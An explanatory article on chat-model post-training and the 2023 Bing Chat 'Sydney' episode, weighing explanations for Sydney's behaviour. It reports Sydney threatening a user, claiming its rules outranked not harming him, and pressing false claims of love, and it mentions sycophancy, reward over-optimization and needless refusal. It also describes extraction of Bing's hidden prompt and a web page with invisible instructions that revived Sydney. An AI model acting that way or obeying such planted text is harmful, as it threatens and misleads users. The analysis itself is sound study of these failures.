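# Why a powerful language model can still make a poor chat assistant

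## From text predictor to chat assistant

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and gives a probability to every possible next token, which is a short word or part of a longer one. Developers first train the network on an enormous collection of web pages, books and code, adjusting its internal numbers (its parameters) so that the token that really came next gets a higher probability. This stage is called pretraining, and it produces a base model. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude are base models that have been through a second stage, post-training, which turns a text predictor into a system that answers people. A company can have an excellent base model and still release an assistant that ignores requests, makes things up or flatters its users. Researchers have offered several competing explanations for why this happens.

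### One prompt and its continuation

OpenAI announced its first instruction-following models in *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022). The announcement shows how GPT-3, a base model from 2020, responded to the prompt "Explain the moon landing to a 6 year old in a few sentences." Instead of an explanation, GPT-3 wrote more requests of the same sort, to explain gravity, relativity, the big bang and evolution to a six-year-old.

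This is quite a good prediction. A base model continues documents, and a lone line asking for an explanation fit for a six-year-old plausibly comes from a worksheet or a page of writing exercises, where the next line is another exercise. An introduction to post-training from the technical publisher O'Reilly gives a similar example, in which GPT-3 might follow "Why do people like golden retrievers?" with questions about labradors and poodles, as a page of FAQ links would.

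The model still contained the knowledge needed for an answer. If a user typed two or three finished question-and-answer pairs before the real question, GPT-3 would often continue the pattern with a sensible reply. This technique, called few-shot prompting, was fragile. O'Reilly notes that a single stray space after the final "A:" could make GPT-3 repeat the word "dogs" endlessly, because the space changes the tokens and therefore which continuations are likely. To get an answer, users had to write the request as a document whose next line would be that answer.

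### The standard pipeline

Post-training in its classic form has three steps. The first is supervised fine-tuning, or SFT. Developers collect prompts, people write good answers to them, and the model trains on the results. For a prompt x and a written answer y made up of tokens y₁, y₂, and so on up to y_T, training lowers this quantity, the loss:

L(θ) = − Σ log π_θ(y_t | x, y₁, …, y_{t−1}), summed over t = 1, …, T

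Here θ stands for the model's parameters, T is the number of tokens in the answer, and π_θ(y_t | x, y₁, …, y_{t−1}) is the probability the model assigns to the t-th token given the prompt and the earlier tokens of the answer. A token assigned a probability of 0.5 adds 0.69 to the loss, and one assigned 0.01 adds 4.6, so the least likely tokens have the most influence on how the parameters change. The loss is the same as in pretraining, but the text is different and the sum usually covers only the answer. After enough examples, a reply becomes the model's most likely continuation of a request.

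SFT gives the model an acceptable answer but doesn't show which of the model's own answers are bad, or how bad. It also weights every token equally, so a wrong date counts no more than an unexpected adjective. Writing each answer is slow, whereas most people can quickly say which of two answers they prefer.

The second step makes use of that. The model produces several answers to one prompt, and a labeller marks which is better. Each judgement gives a preference pair: a prompt, a winning answer and a losing one. To turn a pile of such pairs into a score, developers use the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for rating competitors from the results of their contests:

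P(A beats B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

P(A beats B) is the probability that a labeller prefers answer A to answer B. r(A) and r(B) are the scores of the two answers, and σ is the sigmoid function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Two answers with equal scores each win half the time. An answer that leads by one point wins about 73% of the time, and one that leads by three points wins about 95% of the time. These probabilities depend only on the difference between the scores, so adding ten to every score doesn't change them.

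The scores come from a reward model, which is a language model whose last layer has been replaced so that it outputs a single number instead of next-token probabilities. It trains on the pairs by lowering the loss −log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)), where y_w is the answer that won and y_l the one that lost. The loss on a pair is 0.31 if the reward model scores the winner one point above the loser, and 1.31 if it scores the winner one point below. After training on enough pairs, the reward model can score answers that no labeller has read.

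In the third step, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the model writes its own answers and training shifts it towards those that score well. The quantity to be made as large as possible is

J(θ) = E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π_θ ‖ π_ref)

E[r(x, y)] is the expected reward, which is the average score when x is a prompt drawn from the training set and y is an answer that the current model, π_θ, writes to it. π_ref is a frozen copy of the model from the start of this step, normally the SFT model. KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far π_θ has moved from π_ref. It is the average of log(π_θ(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) over π_θ's answers, and it is zero when the two models behave identically. The number β, which is zero or larger, sets the strength of the penalty for moving. Suppose π_θ is ten times as likely as π_ref to write some answer. The logarithm of ten is 2.3,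 so with β at 0.1 that answer needs an extra 0.23 points of reward to offset the penalty.

The penalty is needed because the reward model's scores are only estimates. The reward model was trained on answers like those the starting model writes, so its scores for very different text are little better than guesses. Without the penalty, a model trained to maximize the score will produce text that scores high but reads badly, a failure that researchers call reward over-optimization.

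This objective has an exact solution. The best possible model gives each answer a probability proportional to π_ref(y | x) · e^(r(x, y)/β), which is the starting model's probability multiplied by a factor that grows with the reward. Suppose the starting model gives a vague, hedged answer 90% of the time and a direct one 10% of the time, and the reward model scores the direct answer two points higher. The probability of the direct answer then rises to 45% with β at 1, 86% with β at 0.5, and more than 99% with β at 0.25. An answer to which the starting model gave no probability stays at zero whatever its reward. The formula shows that the result depends heavily on the starting model, but it does not settle how much a model can learn at this stage, because real training only approximates this solution and real models seldom give an answer a probability of exactly zero.

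The original systems optimized the objective with proximal policy optimization (PPO), which samples answers, raises the probability of those that scored better than expected, and keeps each update small. Some later systems use direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on the preference pairs without a separate reward model.

### InstructGPT

The best-known early use of the whole pipeline for general instructions is InstructGPT, which OpenAI built from GPT-3 and described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022). The team hired about 40 contractors, chosen by a screening test, and used both prompts that customers had typed into OpenAI's online test page and prompts that the contractors wrote themselves. The contractors' prompts were needed at the start because people rarely sent plain instructions to a model that did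 not follow them.

Training used three datasets. Supervised fine-tuning used about 13,000 prompts with answers written by contractors. When the contractors had also written the prompts, half of the answers were 18 tokens or shorter. The reward model was trained on about 33,000 prompts. For each prompt, a labeller ranked four to nine answers, which gives 6 to 36 pairs of answers to compare. Reinforcement learning used about 31,000 customer prompts without human labels. The reward model had 6 billion parameters even when the model being trained had 175 billion, partly to save computing power and partly because training a 175-billion-parameter reward model could be unstable.

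Labellers preferred the answers of the InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of GPT-3 with 175 billion. When both models had 175 billion parameters, they chose InstructGPT about 85% of the time, and 71% of the time when GPT-3 was given a few-shot prompt. Ouyang and colleagues also brought in labellers who had produced none of the training data. These preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate, so the result was not just due to contractors rewarding habits they had put into the data themselves. The results also hardly changed on prompts that customers had sent to GPT-3, so they did not depend on using prompts written for earlier versions of InstructGPT.

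People preferred the answers of a model less than a hundredth the size of GPT-3, though it had the same architecture and did not know more. The difference was that it had been fine-tuned on human data. People were judging whether they liked the answers, and by that measure a small model that attempts the task beats a large one that does something else. In the same work, the models did worse than GPT-3 on several standard tests of reading comprehension and translation after reinforcement learning, even as labellers liked them more. Mixing ordinary pretraining text back into the training repaired most of that loss. Kahn (2022) told *Fortune* readers in *OpenAI says its making progress on “The Alignment Problem”* that academic benchmarks may be a poor guide to what businesses want from language software.

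The kind of fine-tuning mattered too, not just the amount. Ouyang and colleagues also trained GPT-3 on FLAN and T0, two public collections of language tasks phrased as instructions, using about a million examples from each. Labellers liked the resulting models' outputs slightly less than those of the model trained on 13,000 demonstrations, and much less than InstructGPT's.

The headline result has limits. Nearly half of the customer prompts asked for writing, and about another tenth asked for ideas. Success at these tasks depends much more on attempting the right thing than on rare knowledge. The large model, suitably prompted, might well have done better on hard physics questions. Only about 8% of the prompts were chat, so InstructGPT was more a system for following single instructions than for holding a conversation.

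OpenAI suggested at the time that the training "unlocks" abilities GPT-3 already had, because the procedure used less than 2% of the computing power and data that went into pretraining. According to the published figures, SFT and reinforcement learning for the largest model together took about 65 petaflop/s-days (one of these is a day's work for a machine doing a million billion operations a second), or about 1.8% of the 3,640 used to pretrain GPT-3. Such a small amount of training makes large gains in knowledge unlikely, but this is indirect evidence, and the amount of computing power used for this kind of training has since grown.

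### How the pipeline has grown

Companies that sell assistants rarely publish their full training recipes, so the clearest view of a modern recipe comes from open releases such as Olmo 3, a family of models with 7 and 32 billion parameters from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit laboratory. Ai2 announced Olmo 3 on 20 November 2025, and the release includes the data and a saved copy of the model from every stage. The technical report, *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025), describes a chat version, Olmo 3 Instruct, whose recipe recognisably descends from InstructGPT's.

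| | InstructGPT (2022) | Olmo 3 Instruct (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| SFT prompts | about 13,000 | about 2,150,000 |
| Preference prompts | about 33,000 | about 260,000 |
| Reinforcement learning prompts | about 31,000 | about 172,000 |
| Source of the SFT answers | hired contractors | largely other language models |
| Source of the preferences | human rankings | a strong model's answer set against a weak one's, and a model as judge |
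| Preference training | reward model, then PPO | DPO |
| Source of reward in the last stage | reward model | checking programs, and a model as judge |
| KL penalty in the last stage | yes | no |

The SFT set is nearly 170 times as large, and people are mostly no longer involved. Many preference pairs are built without comparing the answers. A 32-billion-parameter model writes the preferred answer and a 0.6-billion-parameter model writes the rejected one, on the assumption that the larger model's answer is better.

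The last stage of training now uses a different kind of feedback. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) classifies post-training methods by how they judge outputs. SFT only provides examples to imitate, preference tuning uses a learned judge, and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards uses a program, such as a unit test or an exact-match check. Olmo 3 uses such programs for mathematics, code and instructions with checkable limits, and uses another language model to score open-ended chat between 0 and 1. Ettinger and colleagues dropped the KL penalty to allow larger changes to the model, and report that this caused neither over-optimization nor instability. This result is less surprising because much of the reward came from checks that are harder to exploit than a reward model.

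Scores from successive training stages again show that a model's chat answers can become much better liked without a similar gain in knowledge. After SFT, the 7-billion-parameter Instruct model scored 21.8 on AlpacaEval 2, a test in which a language model compares chat answers with those of a reference system, with a correction for length. The preference stage raised that score to 43.3, but raised the score on MMLU, a broad exam of factual knowledge, only from 67.1 to 69.1. It also improved more than style, raising the score on a standard set of competition mathematics problems from 65.1 to 79.6.

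Post-training also takes a larger share of the effort than it once did. For the 32-billion-parameter reasoning version of Olmo 3, it took about 9 of the 56 days between the start of training and final evaluation. O'Reilly estimates that post-training uses up to half of all computing power for reasoning models in general. Base models have changed too. Ai2 deliberately mixed instructions and worked reasoning into the later part of pretraining, so a 2025 base model has already been trained on a good deal of assistant-like text, and the two rounds of training are less distinct than they used to be.

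Developers still don't agree on the order of the training steps. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes a fully open model trained with SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning, the same order used for Olmo 3. Apertus 1.5, one of the models examined in *Represented but misread* (2026), was trained with reinforcement learning before DPO, with a final alignment stage after both.

### What makes an assistant poor

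The definition of "poor" should not depend on any theory of the cause. From here on, a poor assistant is one that often fails in one or more of the following ways on ordinary requests, although its base model can do better.

| Failure | What a reader of the transcript would see |
|---|---|
| Ignoring the request | The answer does some other task, or breaks a stated limit such as "two paragraphs" |
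| Repetition | The same phrase or passage keeps coming back |
| Hostility | The answer insults, threatens or belittles the user |
| Flattery (sycophancy) | The answer agrees or praises where accuracy or good advice would require otherwise |
| Needless refusal | The assistant turns down a harmless request |
| Invented facts | The answer states something false, or adds to a summary what the source never contained |
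| Unreadable answers | Length, hedging or clutter hides the point |
| Decline over a conversation | Any of the above becomes more common as the exchange goes on |

An observer can count all of these failures without knowing how the model works. Ouyang and colleagues had labellers do so for several of them, using yes-or-no questions on whether an answer failed to follow the instruction, made something up, or was inappropriate for a customer assistant. On tasks where the answer should have kept to the supplied text, GPT-3 invented material 41% of the time and InstructGPT 21%. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) follows the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 through its training and finds that its rate of sycophantic agreement more than doubled at the DPO stage, and that the increase persisted through reinforcement learning. DPO is also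 the stage that greatly improved the chat scores of one version of Olmo 3.

Trade-offs like that are common. InstructGPT tended to hedge on simple questions. When asked what happens when a cannonball hits a pumpkin at high speed, it replied that no one could accurately predict the outcome. Ouyang and colleagues suspect this happened because they had told labellers to reward humility. Olmo 3 had a problem with length, because the preferred answer in a training pair is usually the longer one and the model learns to write longer answers. Ettinger and colleagues therefore filtered their chat pairs so that the two answers differed in length by no more than 100 tokens. The resulting model scored lower on mathematics tests at that stage, but the team almost always preferred it in informal trials.

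The clause about the base model's ability is the hardest part of the definition to apply. O'Reilly classifies faults by symptom, saying that a wrong answer about history probably comes from pretraining, while condescension or the refusal of a reasonable request comes from post-training. Invented facts are harder to classify. InstructGPT made things up half as often as GPT-3 when working from text in the prompt, so at least some invention comes from how a model behaves rather than from missing knowledge. Where the base model is available, a fair test is to give it a good few-shot prompt and see whether it produces the better answer.

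Decline over a long conversation is the easiest of these failures to miss, because most training and testing covers one answer at a time. In InstructGPT's reinforcement learning step, each episode ended after one prompt, one response and one score. The prompt could contain earlier dialogue, but the objective had no term for how an answer would affect later exchanges. Olmo 3's preference data includes 10,000 multi-turn examples, about 4% of the total, but the two conversations compared in each example differ only in the final turn.

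## Bing Chat in 2023 and the competing explanations

Microsoft opened a limited preview of the new Bing, a search engine with a chat mode, on 7 February 2023. The chat mode ran on an OpenAI model that Microsoft called much more powerful than GPT-3.5, the model then behind ChatGPT. Within ten days, users had published transcripts in which Bing threatened them, argued over plain facts and repeated itself, all of which ChatGPT did far less. Neither company explained how Bing's training had differed from ChatGPT's, so outsiders began to guess why Bing behaved worse.

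### What users saw

Microsoft's internal name for the chat mode was Sydney. The name became public on 8 February, when a student named Kevin Liu got the system to print its hidden instructions.

In one widely shared exchange, a user asked Bing about the film *Avatar: The Way of Water*, which had opened in December 2022. Bing got the release date wrong and then argued that the year was still 2022. Ben Thompson, writing in Stratechery, came to see the exchange as a sign of an "at-times combative personality" rather than just another factual error.

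Marvin von Hagen repeated Liu's trick and posted Bing's instructions on Twitter on 9 February. Five days later he asked Bing what it thought of him. Bing searched the web, found his post and called him a "potential threat to my integrity and confidentiality". It added that its rules were more important than not harming him.

In the best-known conversation, which lasted two hours, Sydney told Kevin Roose, a *New York Times* columnist, that it loved him and that he did not love his spouse. Roose published his account on 16 February, and GeekWire reported that he said the experience had kept him from sleeping.

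An older case tells us more about the causes. Mollman (2023) reported in *'You are irrelevant and doomed'* that Sydney had rattled users months before the launch. On 23 November 2022, someone posting as Deepa Gupta on Microsoft's support forum copied out an exchange with a version Microsoft was testing in India. When the user threatened to report the chatbot, it answered that nobody would listen. Its replies also repeat each other. One begins "That is a futile attempt. You are either desperate or delusional", and the next begins "That is a useless action. You are either foolish or hopeless." Both end by asking to say goodbye, in nearly the same words. The only record is the user's own copy, but it closely resembles what hundreds of people saw three months later.

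### Microsoft's explanation and the five-turn limit

Microsoft said in *The new Bing & Edge*, a 15 February post about the first week of testing, that the problem occurred in sessions of 15 or more questions and had two causes. A very long session could confuse the model about which question it was answering. The model also sometimes took on the tone of the user's messages, which could lead to "a style we didn't intend". Microsoft expected that most people would never run into this, and 71% of testers had given the AI-written answers a thumbs-up.

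Two days later, in a second post titled *The new Bing & Edge*, Microsoft limited chats to five turns per session and 50 per day. A turn was one question and one reply. After five turns, the user had to clear the conversation. The company estimated that the vast majority of users found their answers within five turns. Microsoft soon raised the session limit to six turns and let users choose between "Precise", "Balanced" and "Creative" answers. The session limit eventually reached 30.

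A turn limit stops conversations before they reach the lengths at which the model did badly, but it doesn't change the model. Mikhail Parakhin, the executive in charge of Bing, wrote on Twitter that in long conversations the model lost track of who had said what and began to predict the user's next message instead of replying to the last one. If the text so far was an argument, the most likely continuation was more argument. A base model continues any document this way, which is a good reason to suspect that post-training had not changed Bing's model very much.

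Conversation length doesn't explain everything, though. Bing threatened von Hagen when he asked it a question about himself, apparently without hours of provocation, and Microsoft limited chats to five turns even though it said the trouble began at 15 questions.

### Hubinger's hypotheses

Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, listed several ways the training could have produced this behaviour. He thought it was hard to choose between them without knowing more about how Microsoft and OpenAI had trained the model.

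1. There was little or no RLHF. The system was then close to a base model that was predicting what something called Bing Chat would say.
2. There was RLHF, but with different raters, very different instructions to the raters, or some other change in the process. If raters favour spirited replies, the reward model learns to give spirited replies high scores.
3. The process was ordinary and the result was chance. Hubinger considered RLHF highly dependent on the path that training happens to take, so that one run could end in a quite different persona from another.
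4. The model was structurally different from ChatGPT. For example, it might have been a smaller model trained to copy a larger one, which would be cheaper to run.
5. The model was over-optimized. Hubinger thought its personality resembled those of other models that had been pushed too far towards a high reward score.

He listed two other possibilities separately. One, which he called the scary hypothesis, was that a larger base model makes such behaviour harder to remove. The other was that somebody had deliberately trained the model to play this character.

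Both too little RLHF and too much of it can explain the repetition. A base model loops because a phrase that has appeared twice is likely to appear again, while an over-optimized model loops because the reward model happened to score the phrase highly. One reader of Hubinger's list noticed that Bing repeated itself in a peculiar way, using the same opening each time with a small variation after it. The reader thought this looked unlike the usual faults of RLHF-trained models and wondered whether there was a structural difference.

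The two diagnoses are easier to tell apart by how much the model's behaviour changes with context. An over-optimized model should show its mannerisms nearly everywhere, including in short and polite conversations, whereas a base model's manner depends on the text it is continuing. By most accounts Sydney was reasonably polite until someone started an argument or a search returned something about it, which supports the diagnosis of too little RLHF. This evidence is weak because people mostly published the alarming conversations.

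### Gwern Branwen's argument

Gwern Branwen, an independent writer on AI, argued in February 2023 that Microsoft had skipped RLHF. He believed that OpenAI gave Microsoft an early copy of GPT-4, and that Microsoft hurriedly fine-tuned it on sample dialogues, perhaps with instruction data and conversations from its older chatbots. He also thought live search results then added text nobody had planned for. He drew on several kinds of evidence and kept adding to it for weeks.

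He first considered which model Bing Chat used. Microsoft had described it as better than ChatGPT's, and its chief executive, Satya Nadella, had pointedly declined to confirm or deny that it was GPT-4. Bing Chat also did some things that ChatGPT could not do reliably, and it answered faster, which fitted rumours about GPT-4's design. If Microsoft had a new model, it could not have just reused the finished ChatGPT.

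Gwern also thought Microsoft had far too little time for RLHF. ChatGPT appeared on 30 November 2022, about ten weeks before the new Bing, and in that time Microsoft would have had to collect preference data, train a reward model, get reinforcement learning to work and connect the result to a search engine. He conceded in a footnote that Microsoft had seen the model in the summer of 2022, so the real interval might be nearer six months, but he still thought that short. He also doubted that OpenAI would share its RLHF data and code, since the two companies were rivals as well as partners. Supervised fine-tuning needs only example text and ordinary training code, so an engineer with a hard deadline would choose it.

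Sydney's behaviour also suggested that it had not been trained with RLHF. Gwern took its repetition as a classic sign of a base GPT model, because human raters dislike repetition and RLHF removes it. Sydney's verse was more varied than ChatGPT's, and it would attempt poems without rhyme, which ChatGPT generally would not. When a conversation with Sydney went wrong, it kept getting worse, whereas ChatGPT tended to return to its usual manner. Gwern linked this to how errors compound in models trained by imitation.

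Gwern also studied how Microsoft described its work. Sarah Bird, who led the company's responsible-AI engineering, spoke at the launch about improving the model through fine-tuning in partnership with OpenAI. She described a simulator in which the model played a hostile user and held thousands of potentially harmful conversations with Bing. A labelling system then sorted the results. Her remarks, about 1,100 words long, did not mention reinforcement learning or a reward model. Gwern added that an RLHF-trained model would not have played the attacker so readily.

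Gwern saw the codename as another clue. Microsoft executives had said, without much detail, that it survived because of "pretraining" during development. Gwern suspected this meant fine-tuning on dialogues that contained the name, so deleting it from the prompt would not get rid of it.

Two later pieces of evidence further convinced Gwern. On 1 March, Parakhin explained that the new switch between answer styles involved "differently fine-tuned and RLHFed models", along with different prompts. Gwern took this to mean that RLHF had only just been introduced. Then *The Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had warned Microsoft not to launch with an unreleased version of GPT-4 without training it further, and had said that reducing inaccurate or bizarre responses would take time. Jacob Roach of *Digital Trends* thought that events had shown the warning was right.

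### What Microsoft confirmed and what remains inference

On 14 March 2023, the day OpenAI announced GPT-4, Microsoft confirmed that Bing Chat had been using it. GeekWire quoted Yusuf Mehdi, a Microsoft vice president, telling users of the preview that they had "already experienced an early version of this powerful model". Gwern had been right about that when many people still assumed that Bing ran on a form of GPT-3.5. He then added to his argument that a GPT-4 without RLHF "has now been confirmed", but Microsoft had confirmed only that the model was GPT-4, not that it lacked RLHF.

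The dates make the rest of this explanation plausible. OpenAI has said that it finished GPT-4's initial training in August 2022, then spent six months on fine-tuning with human feedback and other work before release. The Verge reported that Microsoft received the new model in the summer of 2022, so its first copy must have missed most of that work. But the copy serving users in February 2023 could have been a newer one, since Fortune (2023) quoted Mehdi as saying that Bing benefits as OpenAI updates GPT-4.

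Each of the other clues can be read in two ways. "Fine-tuning" was a common term for any training after pretraining, including RLHF, so Bird's use of it doesn't show which kind the model had. She was also speaking to a general audience about testing and filters, and could easily have left out reward models. Microsoft's *The new Bing* (2023), a longer account of the product from April, doesn't mention RLHF either, but this is weak evidence because it covers hidden instructions, search results, content classifiers and turn limits and hardly discusses training. OpenAI's reported warning is stronger evidence that the model was unfinished, but a model that needs more training may already have had some RLHF.

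Parakhin's remark of 1 March is the most direct of these statements, but taken plainly it shows only that Bing had RLHF-trained models three weeks after launch. These may have been Bing's first such models or successors to earlier ones. The *Journal* also reported that a few Microsoft teams had access to the code and parameters of OpenAI's models, which weakens the claim that Microsoft could not have obtained what it needed.

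Gupta's complaint dates from a week before ChatGPT came out, so the race that ChatGPT set off cannot have created the hostile persona, though it can explain why Microsoft shipped the persona without fixing it. Microsoft may have been cutting corners earlier, but then the ten-week deadline doesn't help explain how the model was trained.

Evidence about sycophancy gave Gwern's view modest support. Another participant in the discussion had tested models through OpenAI's public interface and found sycophantic answers in some of the models tuned on human feedback but in none of the base models. Sydney quarrelled with its users, so it looked more like a base model. Gwern called this evidence ambiguous, since Sydney was cooperative enough at the start of most conversations.

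The launch model probably had much less RLHF than ChatGPT. It is a reasonable guess that it had none, but no one at either company has publicly confirmed this. The use of old chatbot conversations is also a guess, with less evidence to support it.

### The prompt and the search results

Bing's replies depended on its input as well as its training. According to Microsoft, that input combined the user's message, the recent conversation, the top search results and a "metaprompt", a set of standing instructions that the user does not see. The model received all of this as text to continue.

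The instructions that Liu extracted gave the model the name Sydney and barred it from disclosing that name. A Microsoft spokeswoman confirmed to The Verge on 14 February that the instructions were genuine. Parakhin disagreed at least in part, writing that the real prompt would have contained worked examples, and Gwern concluded that the leaked text was too unreliable to support any conclusion. Another user replied that the text had changed when Microsoft updated Bing, which would not have happened if the model were reciting a memorized prompt. That user also extracted a sample conversation of the kind Parakhin had mentioned. If most of the leak was real, training is not needed to explain how the model knew its codename, because the name was in the prompt for every conversation.

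The prompt may also account for some of the strange content. Bing described its instructions as "confidential and permanent" even when permanence had nothing to do with the question, and several people traced the phrase to the rules in the prompt. Rules about secrecy and manipulation gave Sydney something to defend, which helps explain what it quarrelled about. They explain less well why it quarrelled, since they didn't require it to threaten anyone and a well-trained assistant with the same rules could decline politely.

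Search created a different problem. Once newspapers and Twitter users had described Sydney as vengeful, a question about Sydney brought those descriptions into the model's input, and a system that continues text tends to continue in character. Von Hagen's case shows the first step of this loop, because the search returned his own post about the rules. Gwern reported that Bing was soon retrieving his comments about it too. Later the developer Cristiano Giardina built a web page with instructions in an invisible font colour, and when Bing read the page, it became Sydney again despite Microsoft's restrictions.

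The loop can only have amplified the behaviour. In November 2022, the Indian test version was already telling a user that she was powerless, when there was no press coverage of a hostile Sydney for the search engine to find. Search also doesn't explain why whatever the model read influenced it so easily. A model with more stable behaviour might have summarized the hostile articles about itself and then continued as normal.

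### A bet about supervised training

The discussion under Paul Christiano's essay "Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research" touched on whether Sydney counts as evidence for RLHF. Christiano, who helped develop RLHF, had compared OpenAI's text-davinci-002, trained with supervised fine-tuning, to its text-davinci-003, trained with RLHF. He judged the difference real but modest. A critic replied that Sydney showed what happens when a company uses the next best alternative to RLHF for a few months, and that the result was "economically unviable" as a product.

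Another commenter agreed that Microsoft had trained Sydney badly, but thought supervised fine-tuning on highly rated answers could produce a much better model. The commenter pointed to Sydney's repetition, which was not a major problem in text-davinci-002 or the early 2022 version of LaMDA, Google's conversational model, even though both were trained without RLHF. If the commenter is right, Sydney lacked good example data, and it is weak evidence about what RLHF adds.

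Gwern objected that Christiano's comparison of the two OpenAI models did not test them hard enough. Two models can score almost the same on ordinary test questions and still differ greatly once thousands of people try to break them. The tests also did not involve live search, which was the feature Sydney's users were attacking.

The critic found the data-quality explanation plausible but doubted it, and offered to bet that if Microsoft tried to repair Bing with more supervised training and no RLHF, its failures would still be substantially more catastrophic than ChatGPT's. This would have been a good test because it held the product fixed and improved only the examples. Microsoft never ran it. According to Parakhin, the company was using RLHF-trained models by 1 March, so the bet's condition was not met. Bing did become calmer, but Microsoft had changed the models, the prompt and the length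 of conversations within a few weeks of each other, and nobody outside the company can tell which change made it calmer.

### What the people who built it said later

Parakhin said in *Shopify’s AI Phase Transition*, an April 2026 Latent Space podcast interview, that Sydney's personality had "not fully" emerged by itself. Most of the 2023 argument had assumed that it was an accident. He did not claim to have planned everything, but recalled that his team had spent a great deal of effort on shaping the personality, drawing on his earlier work on Alice, the assistant of the Russian company Yandex. They had learned there that an assistant should be polite but slightly on edge, because that "draws people in".

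That makes it more plausible that someone trained the character on purpose, a possibility Hubinger had set apart. It also fits a hint from May 2023, when, according to OnMSFT's *Sydney, Microsoft’s infamously unpredictable chatbot, could make a comeback* (2023), Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, suggested that Sydney might return. That would be an odd suggestion if Sydney were only a malfunction. Parakhin's account is consistent with Microsoft's statement that the tone was unintended if the company wanted an assistant with some edge and got one that made threats. He didn't say how Microsoft shaped the character. A team can do this through the prompt, example dialogues or instructions to raters, and the last of these would mean that Sydney had RLHF after all.

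His memory is not fully reliable either. In 2026 he recalled that people in India had complained of the chatbot "gaslighting" them, but in February 2023 he had written that Sydney had run in several markets for a year with "literally zero negative feedback of this type". Gupta's complaint had by then been on Microsoft's forum since November.

He also said that the first Sydney ran on Megatron-Turing, a model built by Microsoft and Nvidia, and he seemed to place the complaints in that period. If so, part of the difficult personality is older than GPT-4, and a lack of RLHF on GPT-4 cannot be the whole cause. However, people familiar with the early work told The Verge that Sydney had "far less personality" until late 2022, which would put the change at about the time Microsoft was testing the new model.

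Rerunning the original system might settle some of this, but that is probably no longer possible, because in August 2024 Microsoft removed the Creative mode through which users could still reach the old model. That same month, a Twitter user got the base version of Llama 3.1, Meta's largest open model at the time, to produce a convincing Sydney rant about Kevin Roose. The rant is weak evidence that a base model without RLHF turns into Sydney when prompted, because Llama 3.1's training text very probably included the Sydney transcripts, and a model can imitate a character described in its training text however the original came to exist.

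## The view that there was too little training data of the right kind

A simple explanation for Sydney's behavior is that Microsoft's example conversations contained few arguments, so the model had little to imitate when a user started one. More generally, on this view, an assistant fails in situations its example conversations don't cover, where it reverts to its base model's behavior.

A shortage of the right training data would explain why one assistant can be excellent at some requests and dreadful at others. It also suggests that developers could improve the assistant by finding the situations it handles badly, writing good replies for them and training it again. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) summarizes a related argument from the writer nostalgebraist that post-training has the model play an assistant character that nobody has fully described, and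 that patterns from pretraining text fill the gaps.

### Number and coverage

"Too little data" can mean too few examples or examples of too few situations. The second is a lack of coverage, which is how much of the range of situations an assistant will meet in use appears in its training examples. The number of examples can't be decisive on its own, since LIMA, a 2023 model, answered general requests well after fine-tuning on only 1,000 chosen examples.

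Public datasets of similar size can differ widely in how many longer conversations they contain. According to *Fixing It in Post* (2025), Tulu, from Ai2, has about 912,000 examples and SmolTalk, from Hugging Face, has about 1,025,000. Only 4.5% of Tulu's examples go beyond one message and one reply, compared with 70% of SmolTalk's.

This view has more trouble explaining how models behave in other languages. More than 96% of InstructGPT's fine-tuning data was in English, yet Ouyang and colleagues found that the model could sometimes follow instructions in other languages. Good behaviour spreads beyond the training examples, so a developer doesn't need an example for every situation. But nobody can reliably predict how far it will spread, which makes it easy to blame any failure on missing data afterwards.

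Hostile users are a particular problem because they look for gaps in the training data. A sample of ordinary requests contains few attempts to provoke the model, but people who enjoy provoking it will try thousands of variations and publish the ones that work.

Some evidence suggests that topics matter too. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) had three open models play 275 characters and recorded the networks' internal activity. From this they computed a direction that separates the default assistant from the average of the other characters. Other language models then played users in conversations of up to 15 turns, with 100 conversations on each of four subjects. All three models stayed close to the default in conversations about coding or writing, but moved well away from it in therapy-like conversations and in philosophical ones about AI.

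The content of the user's latest message predicted 53–77% of the variation in where the model's next reply fell along this direction, but only about 10% of the variation in how far the model had moved since its previous reply. Lu and colleagues conclude that the latest message matters more than the model's earlier position, which suggests that the subject of a conversation contributes more to the problem than its length. A shortage of demonstrations of emotional and philosophical conversations would produce this pattern, but the experiment did not examine the training data. Another explanation is that such conversations might resemble fiction so strongly that they would pull a model out of character even if it had been trained on plenty of examples.

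### How errors compound

The best theoretical argument for this view comes from imitation learning, in which a program learns to copy an expert's actions. Suppose a program learns to drive from recordings of a good driver. The good driver stays on the road, so the recordings contain no examples of steering back from the edge. When the program drifts a little, it reaches a position the recordings don't cover, makes a worse mistake, and ends up even further from anything in its data.

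Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, restate a bound that Ross and Bagnell had proved on the damage:

J(π) ≤ J(π*) + T²ε

J(π) is the learner's expected total cost over T steps, where each step costs between 0 and 1, and J(π*) is the expert's. ε is the average probability that the learner chooses differently from the expert in the situations the expert meets. T appears squared because there are T chances to make a mistake, and one mistake can raise the cost of up to T steps. In some problems, the extra cost does grow with the square of T.

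Mistakes add less to the total cost if they are easy to repair. Suppose one wrong action adds at most u to the total cost when the expert takes over afterwards. If the learner's error rate is ε in the situations it reaches itself, the extra cost is at most uTε, which grows only in proportion to T.

The same arithmetic applies to a chat. Suppose an assistant has a 2% chance of making a mistake on each turn, and every turn after a mistake is also bad. The chance that a 20-turn conversation goes wrong is 1 − 0.98²⁰, or about 33%. The average number of bad turns is the sum of 1 − 0.98ᵗ over turns 1 to 20, or about 3.7. An assistant that makes mistakes at the same rate but recovers by the next turn has 20 × 0.02 = 0.4 bad turns on average.

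| Average number of bad turns | 20-turn conversation | 40-turn conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Never recovers | 3.7 | 12.8 |
| Has a 50% chance of recovering on each later turn | 0.7 | 1.5 |
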